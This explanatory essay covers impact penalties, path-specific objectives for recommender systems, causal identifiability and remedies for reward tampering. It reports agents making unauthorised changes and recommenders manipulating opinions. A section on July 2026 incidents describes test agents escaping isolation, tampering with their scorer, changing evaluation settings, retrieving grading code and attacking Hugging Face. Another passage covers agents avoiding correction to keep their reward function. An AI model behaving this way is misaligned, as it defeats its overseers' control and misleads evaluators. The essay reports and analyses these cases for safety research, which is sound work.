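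Relative reachability measures the loss of options. Let $R(x; y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, with 1 for the state it is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. If the agent is in state $s$ and the baseline is $s'$, the penalty is the average loss over all $N$ states $z$ of the environment:

$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \max\big\{0,\; R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\big\}.$$

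Under an older measure, the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase made that impossible, so breaking a hundred carried the same penalty. Under relative reachability, the penalty grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of $M$ auxiliary reward functions. If $V_i(s)$ is the most that the agent could earn from state $s$ under the $i$-th of them, the penalty is

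$$d_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i} \big|V_i(s) - V_i(s')\big|.$$

The absolute value means the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as losing them. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many goals probably also affects the goal the designer failed to write down.

Both measures need a baseline state, and each obvious choice causes its own trouble:

| Baseline state | Problem | Example |
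| --- | --- | --- |
| The starting state | Interference: the agent prevents changes that others would make | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own good work | It is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts the vase back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Harm that skipping an action would also cause goes unpunished | It spills coffee in a car that would crash if it stopped steering |

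A baseline that skips only the agent's last action also misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the penalty for that action is calculated, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by simulating what would happen next from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing more.

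Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. A badly chosen penalty could be worse than none. In the sushi world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, but agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase world, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, but one penalised using the standard version of relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was the agent never acting. With a baseline that skipped only the last action, agents using either measure did nearly as well as possible in both worlds, and in a third where an agent without a penalty pushed a box irretrievably into a corner. These scores somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the weight $\beta$ was chosen using a measure of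 true performance that the agent couldn't see, and a designer facing a delicate state wouldn't have such a measure.

For a recommender that posts many times a day, offsetting would mean showing the absorbing post, collecting the click, and then showing something that pushes the user's opinion back. A path-specific recommender has no reason to do this because it isn't rewarded for restoring the opinion. Carey explains that an impact penalty, by contrast, adds an arrow to the causal diagram from the delicate variable to the agent's utility. This creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable the designer wanted to protect, so the agent tries to keep the opinion near the baseline.

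### Impact limits for language-model agents

Researchers now apply similar ideas to language models that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rule much like a whitelist to evaluate them, though not to train them. For each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, the benchmark lists the changes that the user authorised, $A_{\text{explicit}}$, and a few bookkeeping changes that come with them, $A_{\text{implicit}}$. If $W(\tau)$ is the set of changes an agent made during a run $\tau$, the collateral damage is

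$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. Most of the successful runs with unauthorised changes involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there were two, where the model should have asked for clarification. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs fell to 4.1%.

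The list of permitted changes is open to dispute. When three people reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, their majority view matched the benchmark's on 72 of the 78 changes where they had a clear majority, but they split on some others. Counting only changes visible outside the workplace halves the overall rate to 7.6%. Telling three of the models to confirm before acting cut the damage by 52% to 71%, but also lowered their task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

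*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training models to avoid such damage using examples of what not to do. None of them taught a model to ask which contact the user meant. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the concern about lost options to actions that look harmless. In its tasks, reading something can make a later change impossible, so an agent has to know when not to read.

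*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. The original method requires the best achievable return under every auxiliary reward, which is impractical to compute for these models, and it offers no principled way to set the penalty's weight. Overman and Bayati replace the returns with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. They raise the weight after a harmful outcome and lower it after safe ones. This determines how large the penalty should be as long as someone can recognise a harmful outcome when it happens, but nobody may be able to do so for effects on a user's political opinions.

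*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the more basic objection that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, which can differ from those of the people it affects. If a post makes a user bad-tempered with their family, but the recommender could still earn as much as before under every auxiliary reward, the penalty is zero.

### Using both at once

Carey suggests choosing between the two approaches based on the designer's concern. If the concern is that a recommender will manipulate its users, a path-specific objective removes its reason to do so and leaves users free to discover new interests. If the designer knows how a variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from that, an impact measure is more suitable. For example, a designer might want a recommender to defend its users against extremist content from other people, which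 a path-specific objective gives it no reason to do.

The two can also work together, and the example with three posts shows an advantage. Suppose the recommender receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for each changed opinion. With ordinary clicks, the absorbing post then scores $0.9 - \lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.4 before the recommender prefers the calm post. With restricted clicks, the absorbing post scores $0.6 - \lambda$, so $\lambda$ only has to exceed 0.1. The penalty then has to outweigh only the post's own appeal, and not the gain from changing opinions, which may be large and hard to predict.

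But the penalty brings back the control incentive. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the recommender shows the calm post and scores 0.5. If it showed the same post but the user's opinion changed as the absorbing post would have changed it, it would score 0.3. The recommender therefore gains by keeping opinions as they are. If the baseline is the user's present opinion, it has a reason to withhold news that might change the user's mind.

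In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) combines five objectives in a strict order of priority. One is a version of attainable utility preservation, which the reward for doing the task can't override. Strict priority avoids having to decide how many clicks a change in opinion is worth, but it can leave the agent with very little to do. Carroll and colleagues analyse an objective that allows only policies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. They warn that because this rules out all influence on preferences, the best policy may be close to doing nothing. They add that both this objective and the path-specific kind prevent a system from helping people to improve their own preferences.

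A penalty can be easier to estimate than a restricted score. Estimating the restricted score requires predicting how a user would have clicked with an opinion they don't have. Carey notes that a penalty can instead compare the distribution of opinions under two policies, which an experiment can measure by showing different posts to different groups. However, this comparison misses changes that cancel out, as when half the users switch from left to right and the other half from right to left.

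### What would show that a state is stable?

A path-specific objective without a penalty relies on the delicate state being stable, meaning that influence not aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one example is enough to prove a state unstable, while evidence of stability is always a matter of degree. A manipulable state is by definition one that some behaviour can harm, and an agent might happen to adopt that behaviour for unrelated reasons.

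A first test of whether a state is stable is to see how it changes under random behaviour. If random recommendations push users towards extreme views, the state is unstable and no further test is needed. If they don't, that is much weaker evidence that the state is stable, because a trained recommender picks the posts with the most direct appeal every time. If those posts also tend to change opinions, it will push users in the same direction thousands of times, even though it isn't rewarded for changing opinions. A useful test therefore has to use the policies that restricted training produces.

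Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on preference shifts offers a way to do part of this before release. They use past users' data to train a model of how preferences change, which can also simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender. In tests with simulated users, the model's estimates were almost as good as those of a method given the true rules for how preferences change. But the model has to predict reactions to a recommender that none of the past users encountered. They also found that a recommender that optimized only one step ahead still shifted preferences, though less than one trained for long-term engagement.

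A trial that randomly assigned real users to the restricted recommender or a plain feed, and then asked about their opinions, would give more direct evidence. It would have to run long enough for slow changes to appear, and its result might not hold for a more capable system. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, population-based training increased the shift in users only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60%, so tests on weaker recommenders would have found no extra effect.

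Farquhar and colleagues argue that political opinions already withstand competing pressures. This is reasonable when a system is one of many influences on a person, but weaker for a recommender that selects most of what the person reads, because it also controls which competing views they see. The other kind of state they consider plausibly stable is one that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes an agent's reward. Evidence of stability is easier to collect in this case, because engineers can record every change to the program and check whether the agent's ordinary behaviour ever causes one.

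## Can the restricted reward be computed from data?

The recommender's restricted scores come from a table that includes click rates for two situations no user is ever in. A real designer would have to estimate those rates from records or experiments. This is often possible when the system makes one choice, but when it acts repeatedly, estimating the rates usually requires an extra assumption that no experiment can check.

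### Three levels of causal question

Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining:

- Association, $P(y \mid x)$: how common is $y$ among the cases where $x$ happened?
- Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$: how common would $y$ be if someone made $x$ happen?
- Counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: where $x'$ and $y'$ actually happened, how likely is it that $x$ would have led to $y$?

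The answers to questions on one level generally don't determine the answers on the next. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, doctors give treatment 0 to their oldest patients, none of whom recover, and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one choice of numbers, the records show recovery rates of 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. But if the doctors gave every patient the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1.

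A procedure based on Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting causal expressions, gets from the first level to the second. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that the procedure is complete, meaning that it finds every causal effect that a given diagram and observational data can determine. When it cannot determine an effect, a randomised experiment may still measure that effect directly.

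Experiments help less with the third level. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) gives the example of asking how many patients who went untreated and died would have recovered with treatment. This question involves two versions of the system, the real one without treatment and an altered one with it, whereas a second-level question involves only one.

The restricted reward has the same form. It combines the effects of the agent's action with the delicate state as it would have developed for the same user under the default action. The designer can run both versions with the same noise in a simulator, but not with a real person.

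### When an experiment is enough

A recommender that makes a single choice avoids the problem. The score for the stirring post depends on how opinions turn out under the calm post and how often people with each opinion click on the stirring one. Because the noise behind the opinion is independent of the noise behind the click, the designer can measure these on different people and combine them:

$$\sum_{o} P(O = o \mid do(\text{calm}))\; P(\text{click} \mid do(\text{stirring}),\, O = o).$$

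Suppose that, unlike in the original example, one user in five keeps their old opinion after seeing the stirring post. In an experiment, these users would click on it 40% of the time. Everyone keeps their opinion after seeing the calm post, so the restricted score is 0.4.

This works only if some users keep their opinion after seeing the stirring post, a requirement statisticians call positivity, or overlap. If the post changes everyone's opinion, as in the original table, no experiment on posts alone can produce the 0.4. The users who keep their opinion must also be like the rest in every other way that affects clicking. If stubborn people click less on everything, the estimate will be too low.

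Sometimes a single kind of data isn't enough. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) describes a case in which exercise affects heart disease both directly and by changing cholesterol. Finding the direct effect in this case requires both an experiment on exercise and observational data.

### The recanting witness

In 2005, Avin and colleagues worked out when experiments can determine the effect along chosen paths. They assumed that researchers could set any variable to any value, including variables such as opinions that nobody can set in practice.

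Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Everything in the example except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. The calculation should then include the direct effect of AZT-induced pneumonia on survival, but not its effect through antibiotics. This requires knowing whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether they would get it without AZT, and no experiment can show both.

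The same question about painkillers has an answer. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researcher can give every patient the headaches they would have had without AZT, and does not have to assign two values to any variable.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, because it "tries to have it both ways". For an action $D$ and an outcome $U$, a variable $W$ other than $D$ is a recanting witness if the diagram contains:

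- a permitted path from $D$ to $W$,
- a permitted path from $W$ to $U$, and
- an excluded path from $W$ to $U$.

Experiments can determine the path-specific effect if the diagram has no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes. If there is a recanting witness, they can't determine it in general. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) gives a version of the recanting-witness condition that is easier to check on a drawing, which is that no permitted path may start with the same arrow as an excluded one. The AZT example fails this condition because the arrow from AZT to pneumonia starts both a permitted path and an excluded one.

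Farquhar and colleagues reverse the theorem's condition, writing that experiments can't determine the effect if and only if there is no such variable. In the original theorem and its restatement in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), experiments can't determine the effect if and only if there is one. This looks like a slip in the wording, because they then name a variable that meets the condition as an example and correctly conclude that, for their path-specific objective, experiments can determine effects over one time step but not over several.

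For example, suppose a recommender posts every day, and today's post affects a user's loyalty. Loyal users click more, but they also read more posts, which changes their opinions. The designer wants to reward the recommender for building loyalty but not for changing opinions. Loyalty is a recanting witness here because the calculation predicts clicks from the loyalty that today's post produces, but predicts opinions from the loyalty that the calm post would have produced in the same user.

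Even if loyalty had no direct effect on opinions, tomorrow's post would be a witness if the recommender adapts to what it observes. That post depends on what happened today and affects both later clicks and later opinions, so the calculation requires two versions of it, one for each route.

### Two models that fit every experiment

The impossibility proof gives two models that predict the same results for every experiment but give different restricted rewards. The simplest pair uses only a coin flip. The agent chooses action 0 (the default) or action 1. The user's mood $W$ is either 0 or 1, two other variables $A$ and $B$ copy the mood, and the reward is 1 when $A$ equals $B$ and 0 otherwise. The restricted reward counts only the action's effect through $A$, so it is computed with $B$ at the value it would have had under the default.

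| Model | Mood under action 0 | Mood under action 1 | Restricted reward of action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | The coin | The coin | 1 |
| Flip | The coin | The opposite of the coin | 0 |

In the no-effect model, $A$ and $B$ both show the coin's result, so they match. In the flip model, $B$ shows the coin's result and $A$ shows the opposite, so they never match.

If an experiment assigns actions at random, half the users end up in each mood under either action, whichever model is true. Forcing $W$, $A$ or $B$ to a chosen value doesn't distinguish the models either, because they have the same functions from the mood onwards. So a designer could run every possible experiment on an unlimited number of users and still not know whether to score action 1 at 1 or 0.

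The arrow from action to mood does nothing in the no-effect model, which one might object to. Avin and colleagues allow such arrows, but their own proof uses two models in which the action matters. The noise is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3.

| Roll | Model X: default, then other action | Model Y: default, then other action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

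In both models, $W$ is 1 with probability 2/3 under the default and 1/3 under the other action. With the reward from the coin example, the other action's restricted reward is 0 in model X, where $W$ always flips, and 2/3 in model Y, where $W$ flips on only one roll.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that even randomised experiments can't refute many counterfactual statements, yet ideas such as fairness to an individual depend on them. De Lara proposes separating what experiments can test from what the analyst has to choose. In the coin example, experiments can test whether each action leaves half the users in each mood, but the analyst has to choose the fraction $p$ of users who would be in the same mood under both actions. The restricted reward of action 1 equals $p$.

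This choice matters because the reward depends on how $A$ and $B$ combine. If the reward were the sum of one part that depends on $A$ and another that depends on $B$, the designer would need only the average of each part and could estimate both from experiments. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception, where the effect can be computed from data despite a recanting witness. In the earlier model with $z = x$, $w = z + x$ and $y = z + 2w$, $z$ is a recanting witness, but the effect along the chosen route is still the product of the coefficients, $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. The designer of the daily recommender therefore has reason to find out whether a change of opinion adds the same amount to clicks for loyal and disloyal users.

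### When opinion and knowledge change together

A learner can lack the data it needs even if there is no recanting witness. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise this objection to the design Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which a recommender predicts what users would have clicked if their opinions hadn't changed.

One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys it. The designer wants to remove the incentive to change how players rank the weapons, so the system predicts purchases using each player's original ranking.

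In one version of the example, the shop sells a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses, and only the ranking of the two swords differs. When the system restores the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in either case, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the expensive one.

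In another version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is also no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so they learn how to handle maces by watching an opponent fight with one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's knowledge | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | Original | Swords | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace overrated | Maces | Mace |
| Mace | Original | Maces | Never observed |

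The restricted reward depends on the last row. A learner could explain the first two rows equally well by assuming that players buy the weapon they rank highest or the weapon they know how to use. In the last row, the first assumption predicts a longsword and the second predicts a mace. Under the second assumption, the system uses knowledge as a proxy for the ranking and pushes the mace exactly as before.

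The recommender with two posts has the same gap in its data. A learner trained on only the two real combinations could estimate that stirring posts get clicks 70% of the time regardless of the user's opinion. It would then give the stirring post a restricted score of 0.7 and keep showing it.

Armstrong and Gorman think such errors will tend to favour manipulation, because the actions that used to raise spending remain correlated with high spending in the data. More data could include a few players who fit the last row, but they may be unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how that artist behaves.

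In a comment replying to Armstrong and Gorman, Everitt agreed that an agent can still influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He and his co-authors had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to distinguish instrumental control from such side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

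Everitt's distinction is sound, but it applies to an agent that maximises the true restricted reward, whereas the agent in the mace example maximises a wrong estimate of it. The diagram correctly shows no path through the ranking, but the learned prediction still counts purchases caused by the changed ranking as effects of the mace.

Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, replied with an example in which the objective works. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as they decline one. They follow a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time, but after one panda post they follow every later panda link. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97. If the user's opinion of pandas never changed, the panda posts would get about 0.66, so the restricted agent shows cats. Holtman says that the agent's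 model already contains these rates, so the example doesn't address how the agent could learn them.

Holtman also doubted that a real site could build an accurate model of one person's original opinions from their clicks. The site would have to pool data from many users, perhaps by grouping users by interest, and would then struggle to separate opinions held before a post from those held after it. Training on only one post per user would keep the two apart but leave much less data. Holtman prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it.

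The game's designer could fill in the missing row with an experiment. For example, some players could meet the opponent with the mace and then read that the mace is no stronger than the longsword. If they still know how to use a mace but go back to their original ranking, the designer could tell from their purchases which explanation is right. The designer could also treat knowledge as delicate, but would then no longer reward the system for teaching people to play.

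### What the designer can assume instead

When no experiment can determine the missing number, the designer can use a simulator. Its functions are known, so the restricted reward has a definite value, but that value may depend on an arbitrary programming choice. A simulator might draw the user's mood at random and reuse the same random numbers in both runs. If the code ignores the action, this gives the no-effect model. If the code flips the mood under action 1, this gives the flip model. Both simulators would match real users in every experiment.

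Farquhar and colleagues accept that estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that all their approximations still remove the incentive, because each uses a value for the delicate state that doesn't depend on the action. This is a good defence against errors in matching the two runs, because those errors may lead the agent to choose a worse action but don't reward it for changing the delicate state. It doesn't help with the proxy problem, where the error is in predicting the reward.

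They also suggest assuming counterfactual independence, which can mean two things. The usual meaning is that different variables have independent noise, even across hypothetical situations. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes how this assumption lets us measure a treatment's effect through one intermediate variable when a second intermediate variable affects both the first and the outcome. The method keeps the second variable at its untreated value everywhere, so it never needs two values for that variable. But Avin and colleagues' theorem already assumes independent noise, so this assumption can't solve the problem when a variable does need two values.

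A stronger assumption is that a variable's value under one action is independent of its value under the other. In the coin example, this gives action 1 a restricted reward of 0.5. The assumption is hard to believe about people, since a user who would be loyal after one post would probably be loyal after another.

The designer can avoid that assumption by replacing the unidentifiable effect with a different one, which *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies. The new effect replaces one of the witness's two values with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the values that the witness takes in similar people. In the coin example this also gives 0.5, but without assuming anything about how one user's moods are related. The designer has to use the draw when scoring the default action too. Otherwise the default would score 1 and action 1 would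 score 0.5 even in the no-effect model, where the actions are identical.

Another option is to calculate the range of values consistent with the data. In Avin and colleagues' example with three rolls, the range for the other action is 0 to 2/3, and their two models give the two endpoints. The default scores 1, so it is better whatever the true value is. In the coin example, the range is 0 to 1, which shows only that action 1 can't beat the default.

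*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) calculates such ranges for the share of people that a treatment harms, either directly or through an intermediate variable. It suggests choosing the policy with the greatest average benefit among those that keep indirect harm below a limit. This approach suits a drug with known side effects better than a recommender that could influence political opinions, because the designer has to say which outcomes count as harm, and people may not agree on which changes in opinion are harmful.

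The separable effects method splits the action into parts. The epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson used the example of a cigarette without nicotine. If nicotine affects health through one channel and the rest of the smoke through another, a trial with nicotine-free cigarettes can separate the two effects, with no need to imagine one person in two situations. A recommender could similarly combine a stirring headline with a calm article. If the headline affects only the click and the article affects only the opinion, an ordinary experiment gives the restricted score. But the method can't separate the two effects of a recanting witness, because they divide only after the action has changed the witness.

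### Changing what travels along an arrow

Some statisticians define path-specific effects without nested counterfactuals. Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, leaves each variable as it is but replaces the information it passes along chosen arrows with a random draw from similar people. The motivation comes from studies in which researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, which changes what the recruiter believes about an applicant's race without changing anyone's race.

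Experiments or suitable observational data can determine these effects even when they can't determine the usual path-specific effect. Díaz also proves that these effects are zero when no mechanism operates along the path. An older substitute, the randomised interventional effect, can be nonzero even then. Suppose posts change the opinions only of people whose clicks don't depend on their opinions. Then no user clicks more because of a changed opinion. But if a researcher gives each user an opinion drawn at random from the whole group, people whose clicks do depend on their opinions can receive the changed opinions of others, and an effect can appear.

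*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) takes a similar approach and criticizes nested counterfactuals more generally. Under the usual definition, measuring one more variable can reveal a recanting witness and make an effect unidentifiable, although more information ought to help.

Díaz describes these measures as descriptive, not prescriptive. They measure how strongly one thing influences another in the world as it is, but not which action would produce a better outcome. A reinforcement-learning objective has to rank actions, so the measures would need adapting before an agent could use them.

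In some systems, a designer can physically send different information along different arrows. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* studies learning problems in which separate mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input at the same time. The agent can try such a combination and observe the reward, so an ordinary experiment can answer a third-level question. A program might allow this by sending different versions of a document to different components. This isn't possible with a user, because the same post affects both their loyalty and their opinions.

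### Working out preferences from clicks

Even if the diagram has no recanting witness, the delicate state may be hidden. A recommender observes clicks but not opinions. The choice rule that Carroll and colleagues assumed in their 2022 work on preference shifts links the two. If $u$ is a user's preferences, $s$ the mix of items on offer and $x$ an item, then

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u}.$$

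A user is more likely to pick an item if it is common in the mix or matches their preferences well. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently they pick the best match. This rule let Carroll and colleagues train their model of changing preferences on past choices.

The training data were 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten choices long, and the rest were used for checking. Most simulated users started with similar preferences. Users with certain other preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

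One of their measures comes close to a restricted reward. It values the items that users chose under the new recommender by the preferences those users would have had under random recommendations. A true restricted reward would also use those baseline preferences to determine which items users chose. The next table compares true and estimated values for recommenders trained on users that the model simulated. The total also includes engagement judged by current preferences and by initial preferences.

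| Recommender | Baseline-preference measure, true | Estimated | Total of three measures, true | Estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without penalty | −1.83 | 1.48 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 4.43 | 4.41 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates were accurate for the recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. For the recommender without the penalty, the estimate of the baseline-preference measure had the wrong sign, and the estimated total was more than twice the true value. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly. But a designer using them to decide whether a recommender was good enough to release would have overrated the more manipulative one.

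The choice rule also partly answers Armstrong and Gorman's objection, because it specifies how a user with any given preferences would choose from any mix of items, including mixes that never occur in the data. This answer depends on the rule being accurate, but Carroll and colleagues found that their method still worked fairly well when the rule was somewhat wrong. They also found that errors in predicting choices, which a designer can observe, were a good sign of how wrong the rule was. They expect real users to be more complicated, partly because beliefs about the world also affect what people prefer.

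### Learning a policy over many steps

*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) addresses how to choose treatments for individual patients based on the treatments' effects along particular causal paths. Shrivastava and colleagues later compared ads in a similar way. Both problems are easier than reinforcement learning because the system doesn't act again after seeing the result.

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) extends the estimation of path-specific effects to a series of treatments with several intermediate variables. It covers only paths that run from one treatment to the outcome without passing through another treatment. Each treatment takes its active value along the chosen paths and a reference value along the others, so an intermediate variable may appear several times in the formula under different treatment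 values.

The two series of treatments are fixed in advance, so a later treatment can't become a recanting witness by depending on an earlier result. A recommender that chooses tomorrow's post after seeing today's clicks doesn't meet this condition. To use the method, the recommender's designer would have to compare fixed schedules of posts and give up much of what makes reinforcement learning useful.

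## Can it remove the incentive to tamper with the reward or the off switch?

A path-specific objective is easier to apply to the machinery that computes an agent's reward than to users' opinions, because the engineers who build that machinery have a good idea of what it would do if the agent didn't interfere. A designer can therefore make the machinery the protected variable, and can try the same with the agent's off switch.

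### Two ways to tamper with a reward

A reward process contains a program that computes the reward, sensors that give the program information about the world, and sometimes a channel through which people correct the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer tampers with the function if it writes itself an update that always returns the maximum reward. A self-driving car tampers with an input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Neither term covers an agent that exploits a badly written reward without touching the process, like the scripts that earned a walking reward by hopping backwards.

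Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. The reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each weight is $+1$ or $-1$. At the start the weights are the wrong way round, so the agent earns reward for rocks. Two tiles in the grid flip the weights when the agent stands on them. On another tile is the user, who corrects both weights if the agent visits. An ordinary agent sets both weights to $+1$ and collects everything. It earns reward along the path the designer wanted, from action to state to reward, and also along a path from action to weights to reward.

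In a second version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. The unwanted path now runs from the action through the camera to the observation and the reward. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

### The incidents of July 2026

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 observation that most agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously no longer holds. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They worked together on ways to fool or alter the automated scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing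 AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents pursued both kinds of tampering, since some of their projects targeted the records they expected the scorer to read and others targeted the scorer itself.

The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They believed it would check how they had reached each answer, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check. METR's staff relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

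OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot".

These incidents show that capable agents act on the process that scores them. They don't show how well a causal objective would have worked, because nobody had trained these agents on one. OpenAI was testing the agents during the attack, not training them, so their pursuit of a passing score must have come from earlier training.

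### Remedies that cut a path

Everitt and colleagues doubt that designers can keep the reward process secure as agents become more capable, so they look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering. For each remedy, the table lists the arrow it removes from the agent's objective and the incentive that remains.

| What the agent uses to score its plans | Arrow removed | Incentive that remains |
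| --- | --- | --- |
| Its present reward function, allowing for later changes in its own behaviour | Later function to reward | Keep the function as it is |
| Its present reward function, ignoring such changes | Later function to reward, and later function to later actions | None |
| The function the user has in mind | Implemented function to reward | Get more informative feedback |
| The function that would exist under a harmless policy | Actual function to reward | Find out what that function would be |
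| Its own beliefs about the world | Observation to reward | Keep its predictive model as it is, unless it ignores later changes |

The simplest remedy uses the present reward function. At step $k$ the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t).$$

Rewriting the program then gains nothing directly, because the old program scores the result. But an indirect path remains. A new program would make the agent act differently later, and the old program also scores the consequences of those later actions:

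$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

An agent that accounts for this path benefits from keeping its reward function unchanged. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

Alternatively, the agent can plan as though its current reward function would determine all its later actions. It then has no incentive to change the function or to preserve it. The user stands on its direct route to the rocks, so it walks into the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to look for the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks.

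A path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline produces this second kind of agent because it holds the protected variable fixed for both later actions and later rewards.

Everitt and colleagues see uses for both kinds of agent. One that preserves its reward function guards it against accidental changes, while one that ignores changes lets people correct it. Designers may not realise which kind they are building. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning tends to ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent takes next, tend to account for them.

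Both kinds also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if people can read the agent's program, and the agent may then gain by rewriting it to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that always uses its current reward function can't prepare for a correction it expects. Direct learning solves this by leaving the implemented program out of the objective. The agent maximises the reward function the user has in mind, which it can neither see nor change, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about that function. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible. Its remaining incentive is to get better evidence, which is usually welcome, though Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The agent also needs a model of how people's feedback relates to what they want. It can't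 learn this model from data because it never observes what they want. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

The remedy based on a harmless policy works like a policy baseline. The agent uses the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It can work out that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. But the agent ignores any correction that people wouldn't also have made under the harmless policy, including corrections of faults they noticed only because of something it actually did.

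Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn its reward function by either of these methods but ignore any future change to the learning method. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing a learning method that caused trouble.

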